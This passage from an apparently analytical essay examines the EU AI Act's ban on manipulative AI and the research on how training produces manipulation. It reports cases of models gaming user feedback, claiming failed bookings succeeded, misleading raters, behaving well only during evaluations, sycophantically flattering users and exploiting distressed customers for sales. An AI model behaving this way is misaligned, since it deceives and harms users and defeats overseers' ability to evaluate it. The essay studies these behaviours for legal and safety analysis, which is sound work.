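A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the distortion and the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition.

Suppose the cancellation chatbot plays on a customer's loneliness, and the customer renews and then can't pay the rent. If the customer would have renewed anyway, the technique didn't cause the decision. And if they couldn't pay because they lost their job that week, the decision didn't cause the harm.

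Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A true remark about empty evenings that the customer can read on the screen is neither, so the ban covers it only if it counts as "purposefully manipulative". The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, without the word "purposefully", so a regulator would have an easier case against a chatbot that invented a cancellation fee.

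The customer's awareness wouldn't protect the company, because Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory explanation, extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't resist.

### How "effect" entered the text

The Commission's 2021 proposal was narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament's amendments led to a final text that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and distortion that is merely an effect of the system. Parliament also added financial and economic harm.

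Not every change widened the ban. The 2021 proposal required physical or psychological harm, but it did not require the harm to be significant.

The final text is awkward because lawmakers removed the need for a purpose in one place but added "purposefully" a few words earlier. One way to reconcile the two is to require that someone chose the technique, but not that they wanted its consequences. For example, the makers of a language-learning app might deliberately make users feel guilty about missing lessons. They want people to learn Spanish, but some users stop sleeping properly. On this reading, the ban covers the app because of its effect, but it would not cover a chatbot that learned by itself to induce guilt.

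The Commission rejects that result. It defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's autonomy or "objectively aim" to do so. It adds that neither the provider, the deployer nor the system needs to intend harm. The phrase "objectively aim" is close to the objective aims of competition law. It lets the Commission keep the word "purposefully" without requiring that any person had the purpose.

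This is a generous reading of an adverb that normally describes intent. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act. The best argument for it is that the ban aims to protect people's autonomy, and a chatbot can impair a customer's ability to decide just as much when its developers didn't expect it to. A court could accept that argument, but it could also conclude that lawmakers would have left the adverb out if they had meant to cover unintended manipulation.

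### Whose objective counts

The ban covers a manipulative technique only if its objective or effect is to distort behaviour. In paragraph 82 of the February text, the European Commission writes that the objective can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. It includes the system's own objectives by relying on the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows them to be implicit. A company might give its chatbot the explicit objective of keeping customers. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down, and the Commission thinks such an objective can be manipulative even if nobody programmed the system to manipulate.

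The Commission distinguishes this objective from the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Few companies would describe their product as manipulative, so a regulator can't rely on these materials to identify the objective.

The Commission's examples are narrower than its principle, because in both of them a person made the relevant choice. One is a chatbot built to flash hidden images or exploit emotional dependency so that people make harmful financial decisions. The Commission calls these techniques "objectively a design feature", which resembles the way the Court of Justice infers an agreement's aim from its terms. The other is a system deployed to impersonate people. The Commission doesn't show how an authority would identify an objective that belonged only to the system.

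Paragraph 83 makes that problem less urgent, because the effect of a technique can satisfy this part of the test even if the provider or deployer did not intend to distort behaviour. Intent alone also satisfies it, but the other conditions must still hold.

### What counts as an effect

To explain material distortion, the Commission draws on EU consumer law, which uses the same concept for unfair commercial practices. Under that law, an authority has to show that a practice is likely to affect the decisions of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. It doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender, the Court of Justice accepted that even this average consumer can have cognitive biases.

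The Commission wants authorities to ask a similar question about the average member of the group an AI system targets. If the manipulation is too personalised for an average to reveal much, they can examine how it affects specific people.

This makes an effects case easier to bring, but the Commission equates "likely" with "capable", which competition law treats as different standards. A chatbot that could talk one exhausted user in 10,000 into a bad decision is capable of distorting behaviour, but is unlikely to distort the average user's.

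Companies could also argue from the Act's wording that the ban applies only if at least one real decision has changed. The Act applies "reasonably likely" to the harm, not to the distortion, and refers to techniques "causing" people to take a different decision. The Commission replies that the AI Act complements consumer law and that authorities should apply the two consistently. Its position seems more sensible in practice, because otherwise a regulator relying on effects would have to wait until a system had changed someone's decision, even though the Act expressly covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

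### Learned and "merely incidental" manipulation

In paragraph 69, the European Commission writes that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It cites Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn manipulation by imitating its training data, and adds that a system may also learn to game human feedback.

Paragraph 73 takes the same approach to deception that a system learns because deceiving improves its performance. One example is a system that detects an evaluation, behaves well until it ends, and then resumes the unwanted behaviour.

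But the Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour. Such behaviour doesn't count as a purposefully manipulative technique, as long as the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

The Commission doesn't define "incidental". The word plausibly refers to behaviour that turns up occasionally, as opposed to behaviour that training has reinforced. If it meant only "unintended", the exception would cover everything a system learns by accident. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with the cancellation chatbot. If it brings up loneliness in three of them, with no obvious pattern, that looks incidental. If 300 of the test customers mention living alone and the chatbot brings up loneliness with 240 of them, it seems to have learned that the remark works on people who live alone.

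Even this distinction is not very reassuring at scale, because three in 1,000 would mean 3,000 manipulative conversations among a million customers. That is probably why the Commission also asks about precautions. It suggests telling users what a system can and cannot do, giving them control, complying with other relevant laws, and following industry standards for safe development. It also says that testing before release can reduce manipulative effects.

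This brings something like negligence into the ban. In many legal systems, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen. When the Commission considers whether a technique is reasonably likely to cause harm, it likewise asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures. Harm from outside events that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count.

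The structure is odd because precautions are normally evidence of a company's conduct, whereas the Act's test concerns the technique the system deploys. Two chatbots could send the same messages to the same customers, yet only one would count as using a "purposefully manipulative" technique, because its provider had done less testing.

Without some such exception, even the most careful provider might be unable to offer a chatbot lawfully, because any widely used chatbot will sometimes produce a manipulative sentence. But AI developers have a large influence on what counts as standard practice in their industry. If they all train on customer approval and none of them test for manipulation, following standard practice does little to prevent it.

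It is also unclear who has to prove that the precautions were adequate. If they work like a justification in competition law, the company should prove it, and it has the test records. If they help determine whether there was a prohibited technique at all, the burden of proof would naturally fall on the authority. The Commission adds only that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, without explaining whether that helps or hurts the company.

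### The wellness chatbot

In paragraph 84, the European Commission applies the ban to harm that a provider may not have wanted. In its example, a company offers a chatbot that gives personal advice on exercise and mental well-being. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively, without resting or drinking water. It is reasonable to expect that some users will follow this advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission concludes that the ban applies if the provider hasn't taken appropriate precautions.

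It helps to add some details. Suppose the company rewarded the chatbot whenever a user logged a workout, and the chatbot learned to tell anxious users that a day of rest would undo weeks of progress. The case would then go as follows:

- **Technique.** The chatbot exploits the users' anxiety. If it had only miscalculated a safe running distance, that would look more like an ordinary factual error. The Commission may treat such errors as outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but it is less forgiving in sensitive areas such as health.
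- **Distortion.** Anxious users train on days when they would otherwise have rested.
- **Harm.** A heart attack is clearly significant. Nobody needs to have had one yet, as long as it is reasonably likely.
- **Precautions.** The company never checked what the chatbot says to anxious users, although it is easy to foresee that a reward for workouts could encourage too many of them.

The Commission doesn't have to ask whether the company, or in some sense the chatbot, wanted people to overtrain. In this respect, the example shows that the ban can deal with unplanned manipulation quite simply, as long as a court accepts that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

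The meaning of "reasonably likely" is also unclear in this example. If the chatbot has two million users and one in 100,000 suffers a serious injury each year, each user is very unlikely to be hurt, but about 20 people a year will be. The Commission refers to harm to "certain users", which suggests it would count such harm as reasonably likely.

If the company had tested the chatbot on simulated anxious users, corrected the problem and watched for complaints, it would have a good argument that any remaining cases were incidental. If a user still had a heart attack after reading one of the remaining messages, the harm would be just as serious, but the ban would probably not apply.

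### Where the comparison with Article 101 breaks down

The Commission also describes systems that it considers lawful although they use covert or manipulative techniques, or designs that make people more engaged.

| System | What it does | Likely harm | Commission's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellness chatbot | Exploits vulnerabilities, so that users exercise dangerously | Serious health problems | Prohibited without appropriate precautions |
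| Chatbot for giving up smoking | Uses subliminal techniques to change habits | Temporary discomfort | Not prohibited |
| Security training | Imitates scams and exploits biases without trainees' knowledge | None that is significant | Not prohibited |
| AI companion | Uses a human-like design to keep people engaged | No serious harm or unhealthy dependency | Not prohibited |

The security training shows how far the ban differs from restriction by object. The training's designers want to distort people's behaviour for a while, and they succeed, but that alone does not breach the ban. An authority that has established a harmful object in competition law does not have to prove harmful effects, whereas one that has established a manipulative objective under the AI Act must still show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

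The difference is even clearer when the scheme fails. If ten firms agree to fix prices and customers switch to an eleventh, the agreement is still a restriction by object. But the AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply to a chatbot designed to frighten people into handing over their savings if it is so clumsy that nobody would fall for it, even though the company's objective is obvious. A regulator with a memo ordering the manipulation would still have to predict how people would respond.

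Proving "objective" under the AI Act therefore saves a regulator much less work than proving "object" does in competition law. In principle, the regulator does not have to show that the technique can distort behaviour. But the harm has to result from distorted behaviour, so the regulator still needs most of that evidence to prove harm.

The two phrases refer to different things. In Article 101, the object or effect is the restriction of competition, which is itself the harm that the law is meant to prevent. In Article 5(1)(a), the objective or effect is the distortion of behaviour, which is closer to process harm, the wrong of bypassing someone's reasoning. Article 5(1)(a) then requires outcome harm as a separate condition.

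Some of the neighbouring bans in Article 5 are closer to restriction by object. For instance, the Act prohibits building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. An authority does not have to show that the database harmed anyone, because lawmakers had already decided that the practice was bad enough to ban without such proof. They could have treated manipulation the same way, but a ban without a harm condition would also have covered the security training.

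Article 5(1)(a) has no exemption for benefits like the one in Article 101(3), but the Commission considers benefits when it assesses harm. It excuses the chatbot for smokers partly because better health outweighs the discomfort of quitting. That is probably right for smokers, but the same reasoning lets companies argue that their own manipulation is good for people without having to meet the conditions that competition law would impose.

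### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold for the ban high and some of its elements very subjective. It gives the example of techniques that influence how people form values and opinions. An authority can check whether someone bought an insurance policy, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has distorted someone's opinion of their family.

The Commission's account of significant harm doesn't remove much of this uncertainty. The Commission tells authorities to consider the severity and context of the harm, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Incitement to self-harm is serious enough to count as significant, but bruises and short-lived discomfort usually aren't. The Commission gives no formula for cases in between, and it says psychological harm is particularly difficult to measure because it may build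 up slowly.

The ban may also fail to cover small losses to many people. Suppose the cancellation chatbot plays on customers' loneliness and persuades 500,000 of them to pay for one more month at €12. Together they lose €6 million. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also writes that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. On that basis the ban probably wouldn't apply, because each customer loses only €12.

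The Commission's general answer is that a ban with such high fines should be narrow, and that other laws still apply to less harmful manipulation. That is a good answer for the €12 renewals, since consumer law covers purchases and doesn't require significant harm. It is less convincing if an AI companion gradually persuades someone to drop their friends, because there may be no purchase.

Vague terms are also normal in a new law that courts have had little chance to clarify, but companies have to decide now what to test. Too much uncertainty might lead cautious companies to avoid useful products such as mental health support, while less cautious ones carry on.

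The European Commission reviewed the list of bans in May 2026. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list yet, mainly because they had little experience of applying the bans. The Commission thought the existing bans already covered the most harmful cases of addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and potentially the most harmful therapy chatbots. It promised to monitor these products and AI companions closely.

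This is weak evidence that the threshold is right. Just over 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed new bans, but the Commission counted people who didn't answer the question as satisfied with the list. It also consulted a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents, whose short summaries were often too vague to classify under the Act.

### Fines, fault and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million.

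Unlike competition law, the AI Act doesn't expressly limit fines to intentional or negligent infringements. Under Article 99(7), authorities consider several factors when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. These include whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and the company's degree of responsibility given the technical and organisational measures it took.

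Read literally, this would allow a fine without any fault. But the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about data protection law in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), where it held that authorities could fine only intentional or negligent infringements. If it treats the AI Act the same way, precautions could help a company on three questions: whether the technique was purposefully manipulative, whether harm was reasonably likely, and whether the company deserves a fine.

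The rules for enforcing the ban took effect on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the ban itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. If the subscription company built its chatbot on another firm's model, its case would normally go to a national authority. In May 2026 member states were still choosing those authorities, although the deadline had been August 2025.

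The first prominent investigation concerns hacking, not manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these incidents as the first test of enforcement, which suggests that no significant manipulation case preceded them.

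Lawmakers have since shown how they might write a clearer rule for unintended behaviour. The bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. According to recital 12 of the amending law, the bans cover providers if they intended the system to produce such material, or if this was a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they lacked reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the bans only if they use a system for that purpose.

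This wording is much easier to apply to a trained system than "purposefully manipulative", because no one has to find an objective in the system. "Reproducible" is also more useful than "incidental", because testers can check whether the behaviour keeps recurring. But lawmakers left the manipulation ban as it was. A provider could argue that lawmakers know how to write a rule about foreseeable outcomes and safeguards, and chose not to write one for manipulation. A regulator could answer that the ban already covered effects, so it didn't need the change.

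## How training produces manipulation nobody intended

Whether a company could have foreseen that its chatbot would manipulate people depends on how training produces manipulation and on what researchers had published when the company trained the chatbot. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues had little more than an argument that training could produce manipulation nobody intended. Since then, several groups have trained models to win approval, sales or votes and measured the results, and OpenAI has had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT.

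### How a small preference becomes a habit

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, and the reward measures only a stand-in for benefit, such as approval, clicks or sales. Better answers can raise the reward, but so can answers that exploit a person's weaknesses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect mathematically. RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and by sycophancy they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, a simple case of their result is:

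odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*β* × *g*)

Here *g* is how much more reward an agreeing answer earns than a correction, and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. The usual method of turning their choices into rewards then gives *g* = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the model agreed with users' mistakes 20% of the time before training, it will do so about 41% of the time at *β* = 5 and 65% at *β* = 10. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate would fall to about 8% at *β* = 5.

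So training can amplify a bias in the ratings, but it doesn't create one. To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. Replies that agreed with the user scored higher than replies that corrected them on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting harder for reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Although human feedback therefore discouraged sycophancy on most questions, a model trained on such feedback was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

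### Where the behaviour comes from

Unintended manipulation can come from three sources. A model learns manipulative techniques by imitating human writing, which includes plenty of manipulative text. Rewards from users or raters then reinforce whichever of those techniques score well. Competition for an audience adds pressure to manipulate, because an honest message that people like can still lose to a dishonest one that they like more.

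In practice, the sources of manipulation are hard to tell apart. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid against each other for work. In one set of single-round bids, four models were deceptive at rates of 84% to 94%, although their instructions didn't mention deception and the experiment had not yet let them adapt. But those models had already been through their developers' training, so imitation may not be the whole explanation.

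Manipulation can also start with an instruction. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

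Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The operator chose the goal, so this manipulation didn't come purely from training. But the simplest instruction only told the model to get the customer to pick an option, and didn't suggest exploiting anyone. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

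### Learning from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs up and thumbs down (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

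| Conversation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreeing | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

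The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar increases in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible.

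If 2% of a chatbot's users reward harmful behavior, a tester who reads 200 random conversations would expect to find only about four with those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior even when every user rewarded it, and when only 2% did, the chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that the researchers decided simulated users would reward harm, so it is not very surprising that the chatbot learned to do harm. The targeting is more informative, because nobody told the chatbot to treat the two groups differently. It also shows why users' feedback may be riskier than paid raters'. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

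### Misleading the raters

The best-known experiment on raters has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer and gave 10 students ten minutes to check each program.

Training made people approve of the models' work more often but barely made the work more accurate. With a reward based on general human preferences, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

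In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll looked at the original study's code and found that it cut the stories short. In 86–88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. When they fixed this and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

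They re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but it falls far short of showing that ordinary training misleads people. The corrected experiment suggests that the danger is greatest when a model has no honest way to raise its score, as when the booking system fails.

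The three critics accept the general mechanism. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, and all three agree that training on users' feedback has caused the problem in real products.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the third source. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's reasons too. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

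The table gives results for the version that included reasons. "Gain" is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | False or misleading messages before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

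El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is a clear change. Their 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches is a much weaker result. It amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three rounds of grading there was no difference.

Harmful content, which included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, rose in nine of ten combinations of model and content type. The pattern was less consistent when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misleading sales claims and populism rose again, but election disinformation was flat on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

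They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The skill learned on simulated customers therefore carried over to real ones. This doesn't show that deception persuaded them, since very few of the descriptions were deceptive.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

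OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed memory, and used newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the cause.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same signals OpenAI had just trained the model to improve.

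Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### Do the experiments describe real users?

Two large studies of real users support parts of the mechanism. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and too much of this training led it to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward for hearts also tended to conflict with safety, partly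 because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for any that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A developer who rewarded approval alone would therefore be pushing the model towards responses that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

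Williams and colleagues found in simulation that a chatbot learned to pick out vulnerable people, but neither study shows this. Researchers can't easily run that experiment on real users, because it would mean training a chatbot to harm them. The models in the controlled experiments were also small by current standards. Larger ones might be better at manipulating people, but they may also have more effective safety training.

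It is also debatable whether flattery is manipulation. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the flattery undermines someone's reasoning. Telling a user that their poem is lovely may not undermine it. Telling them that a bad business plan is sound comes closer, because it misrepresents the facts they are reasoning from, and encouraging them to act on the plan while they are angry comes closer still. Sharma and colleagues add that high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. The GPT-4o episode therefore shows that training on approval can produce unwanted influence in a widely used product, but not that all of this influence was manipulative.

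### Precautions that can backfire

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour hardly decreased, though its scores on standard safety tests improved. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

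Collecting people's ratings later looks more promising. In *RLHS* (2025), a simulated shopping assistant that learned from immediate ratings falsely claimed that products met customers' needs. It became more truthful when the simulated customers gave their ratings after seeing the consequences of their purchases. Delaying ratings makes sense when a buyer can discover that a television lacks a feature, but it would be harder for advice whose effects take years to appear.

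Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in a full training run. The method also depends on reliably detecting agreement, which can be subtle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training models to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to spot.

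### What a developer could have foreseen

OpenAI released its update in April 2025, about five months after Williams and colleagues published their experiment with the same kind of signal, thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its written rule against sycophancy is good evidence both that it didn't want the behaviour and that it knew the behaviour was possible.

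The company had a better excuse for not foreseeing how severe the problem would be. Its main reward had worked until then, and the published experiment used a small model and users designed to reward harm. That excuse became much weaker for every developer in May 2025, when OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Since then, it has been hard for developers to argue that they couldn't expect a reward for approval to produce a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear.

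Rewarding a model for sales is a less clear case. A company that read El and Zou's paper would know that such training might add false claims, but could fairly reply that the effect on sales pitches was tiny and uncertain. El and Zou also report that OpenAI's service for customizing models rejected their election data, but at the time had no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

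The failed replication complicates this only a little. Foresight has to be judged by what people knew at the time, and a developer in 2024 had reason to take Wen and colleagues' findings seriously. A company deciding today should give them less weight.

Developers can now also check for a problem before training. Suppose the subscription company uses a model to predict which replies will keep a customer, and plans to use those predictions as the reward. It could write 100 replies that play on loneliness and 100 that only explain the options, and compare their scores. If the first group scores higher, the company has good reason to expect training to push the chatbot toward playing on loneliness. This check would matter for the Commission's exception for "incidental" manipulation, which depends on the precautions a company took.

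The check works only for weaknesses that someone thinks to test, and a chatbot may learn to exploit others. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest testing distress and money trouble first. In the open models they tested, a sales goal increased exploitation of customers in distress and of those with money trouble, but not of those who said they had nobody to talk to.

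## What counts as the aim of a trained system

A developer can foresee that training may produce manipulation even if the developer isn't aiming for it. Foresight matters for negligence, but the AI Act's ban also refers to an "objective", which the European Commission thinks can belong to the system itself. "Aim" could mean at least five things here, and different people hold the evidence for each.

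| What "aim" could mean | In the cancellation chatbot | Main evidence | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's purpose | Managers want to make customers feel too lonely to leave | Memos, emails, testimony | The company |
| The reward | Training scored the chatbot on renewals | Reward code, training data, logs | The developer that trained it |
| The operator's instruction | Hidden text tells the chatbot to get the customer to renew | The instructions themselves | The business that runs the chatbot |
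| The learned goal | The chatbot selects replies because they lead to renewals | Experiments that change the situation and watch the response | Whoever can run controlled tests |
| The pattern of attempts | The chatbot plays on loneliness mostly with people who live alone | Many conversations | Anyone who can use the chatbot or collect transcripts |

A developer's intentions, the results it rewards in training, the instructions it writes and the behaviour the system learns can all differ. A company may want contented customers, train its chatbot with a reward for subscription renewals, give it harmless instructions and still end up with a chatbot that exploits users' loneliness.

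### What the company wanted and what it rewarded

Sometimes a company's purpose is on record. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that the people behind it knew their product would exploit "a vulnerability in human psychology". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that even a remark like this has only a tenuous connection to how the system influenced any particular user. Documents can also mislead by stating a good aim that the system doesn't follow. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If nobody planned the behaviour, there may be no record of a purpose.

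The reward is closer to what shaped the system. To look for incentives in it, Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of what the system can influence. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. The cancellation chatbot has at least two such paths:

- reply → customer's mood → renewal → reward
- reply → customer's understanding of the service → renewal → reward

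A reward for renewals gives the chatbot an incentive both to make people sad and to inform them. The diagram can't show which path the chatbot learned to follow. Almost any useful system would look suspicious on this test. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and needs that incentive to be useful.

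A system trained with a harmless reward could still be manipulative, because it may have learned manipulation by imitating its training text. An investigator would need to see the whole training process, including how long a period the reward covers. The period matters because one video can't get a viewer addicted, but a system scored on months of viewing could learn to do so.

Outsiders rarely get that kind of access. Carroll and colleagues point out that Twitter published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Companies also have little reason to help someone prove that their product manipulates people.

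### A goal in the instructions

An operator's instruction is the easiest aim to identify, if the investigator can obtain it, but the same instruction can produce very different results in different models. In the hidden sales goal study by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini models pushed the operator's option in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when the instructions stated the goal openly. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.3%, and it was less likely to use a customer's money trouble to press the sale than to use a customer's statement that money was no issue.

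*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how instructing a language model to pursue a goal affects how much it manipulates users. One model played a user in 1,000 invented situations, such as choosing a product or seeking emotional support, and another played the assistant. After four exchanges, an AI judge scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. For two models, the researchers then repeated the conversations with an added instruction. In one version, the assistant was to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user to an option or making them more dependent. In the other, it was to protect the user's independence.

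With the goal-pushing instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, and the simulated user resisted less. Some of this is unsurprising, since the instruction could ask for dependency outright. But the protective instruction lowered the same scores by 1.41 and 1.03, which suggests that much of the behaviour was already there before anyone added a goal. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction changed the user's resistance much. These were small changes in scores that one AI gave to another AI's conversation with a third, so they are weak evidence about real users. They do show that an instruction's effect depends heavily on the model that receives it.

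Investigators who can't see the instructions have to work from the conversation. Jiang and colleagues built automatic detectors for this situation, which a consumer body with a pile of complaint transcripts might face. The detectors had two separate jobs:

1. Does a sales push exploit something the customer disclosed? Detectors trained for the task were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, and 83% if they also saw the customer's message. General-purpose language models without that training managed at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%.
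2. Did the push come from an operator's goal? Models sometimes push an option unprompted, so a push alone doesn't prove that anyone asked for it. The nine open models did so in 13.9% of replies with no goal, against 54.1% with an openly stated one.

The second job became very hard when the operator told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. The detectors' score on commercial models they hadn't seen fell from 93.7 to 53.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two people who tried it on a sample of 50 replies got 56% and 66% right. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score to 84.3, but an operator could always invent another style.

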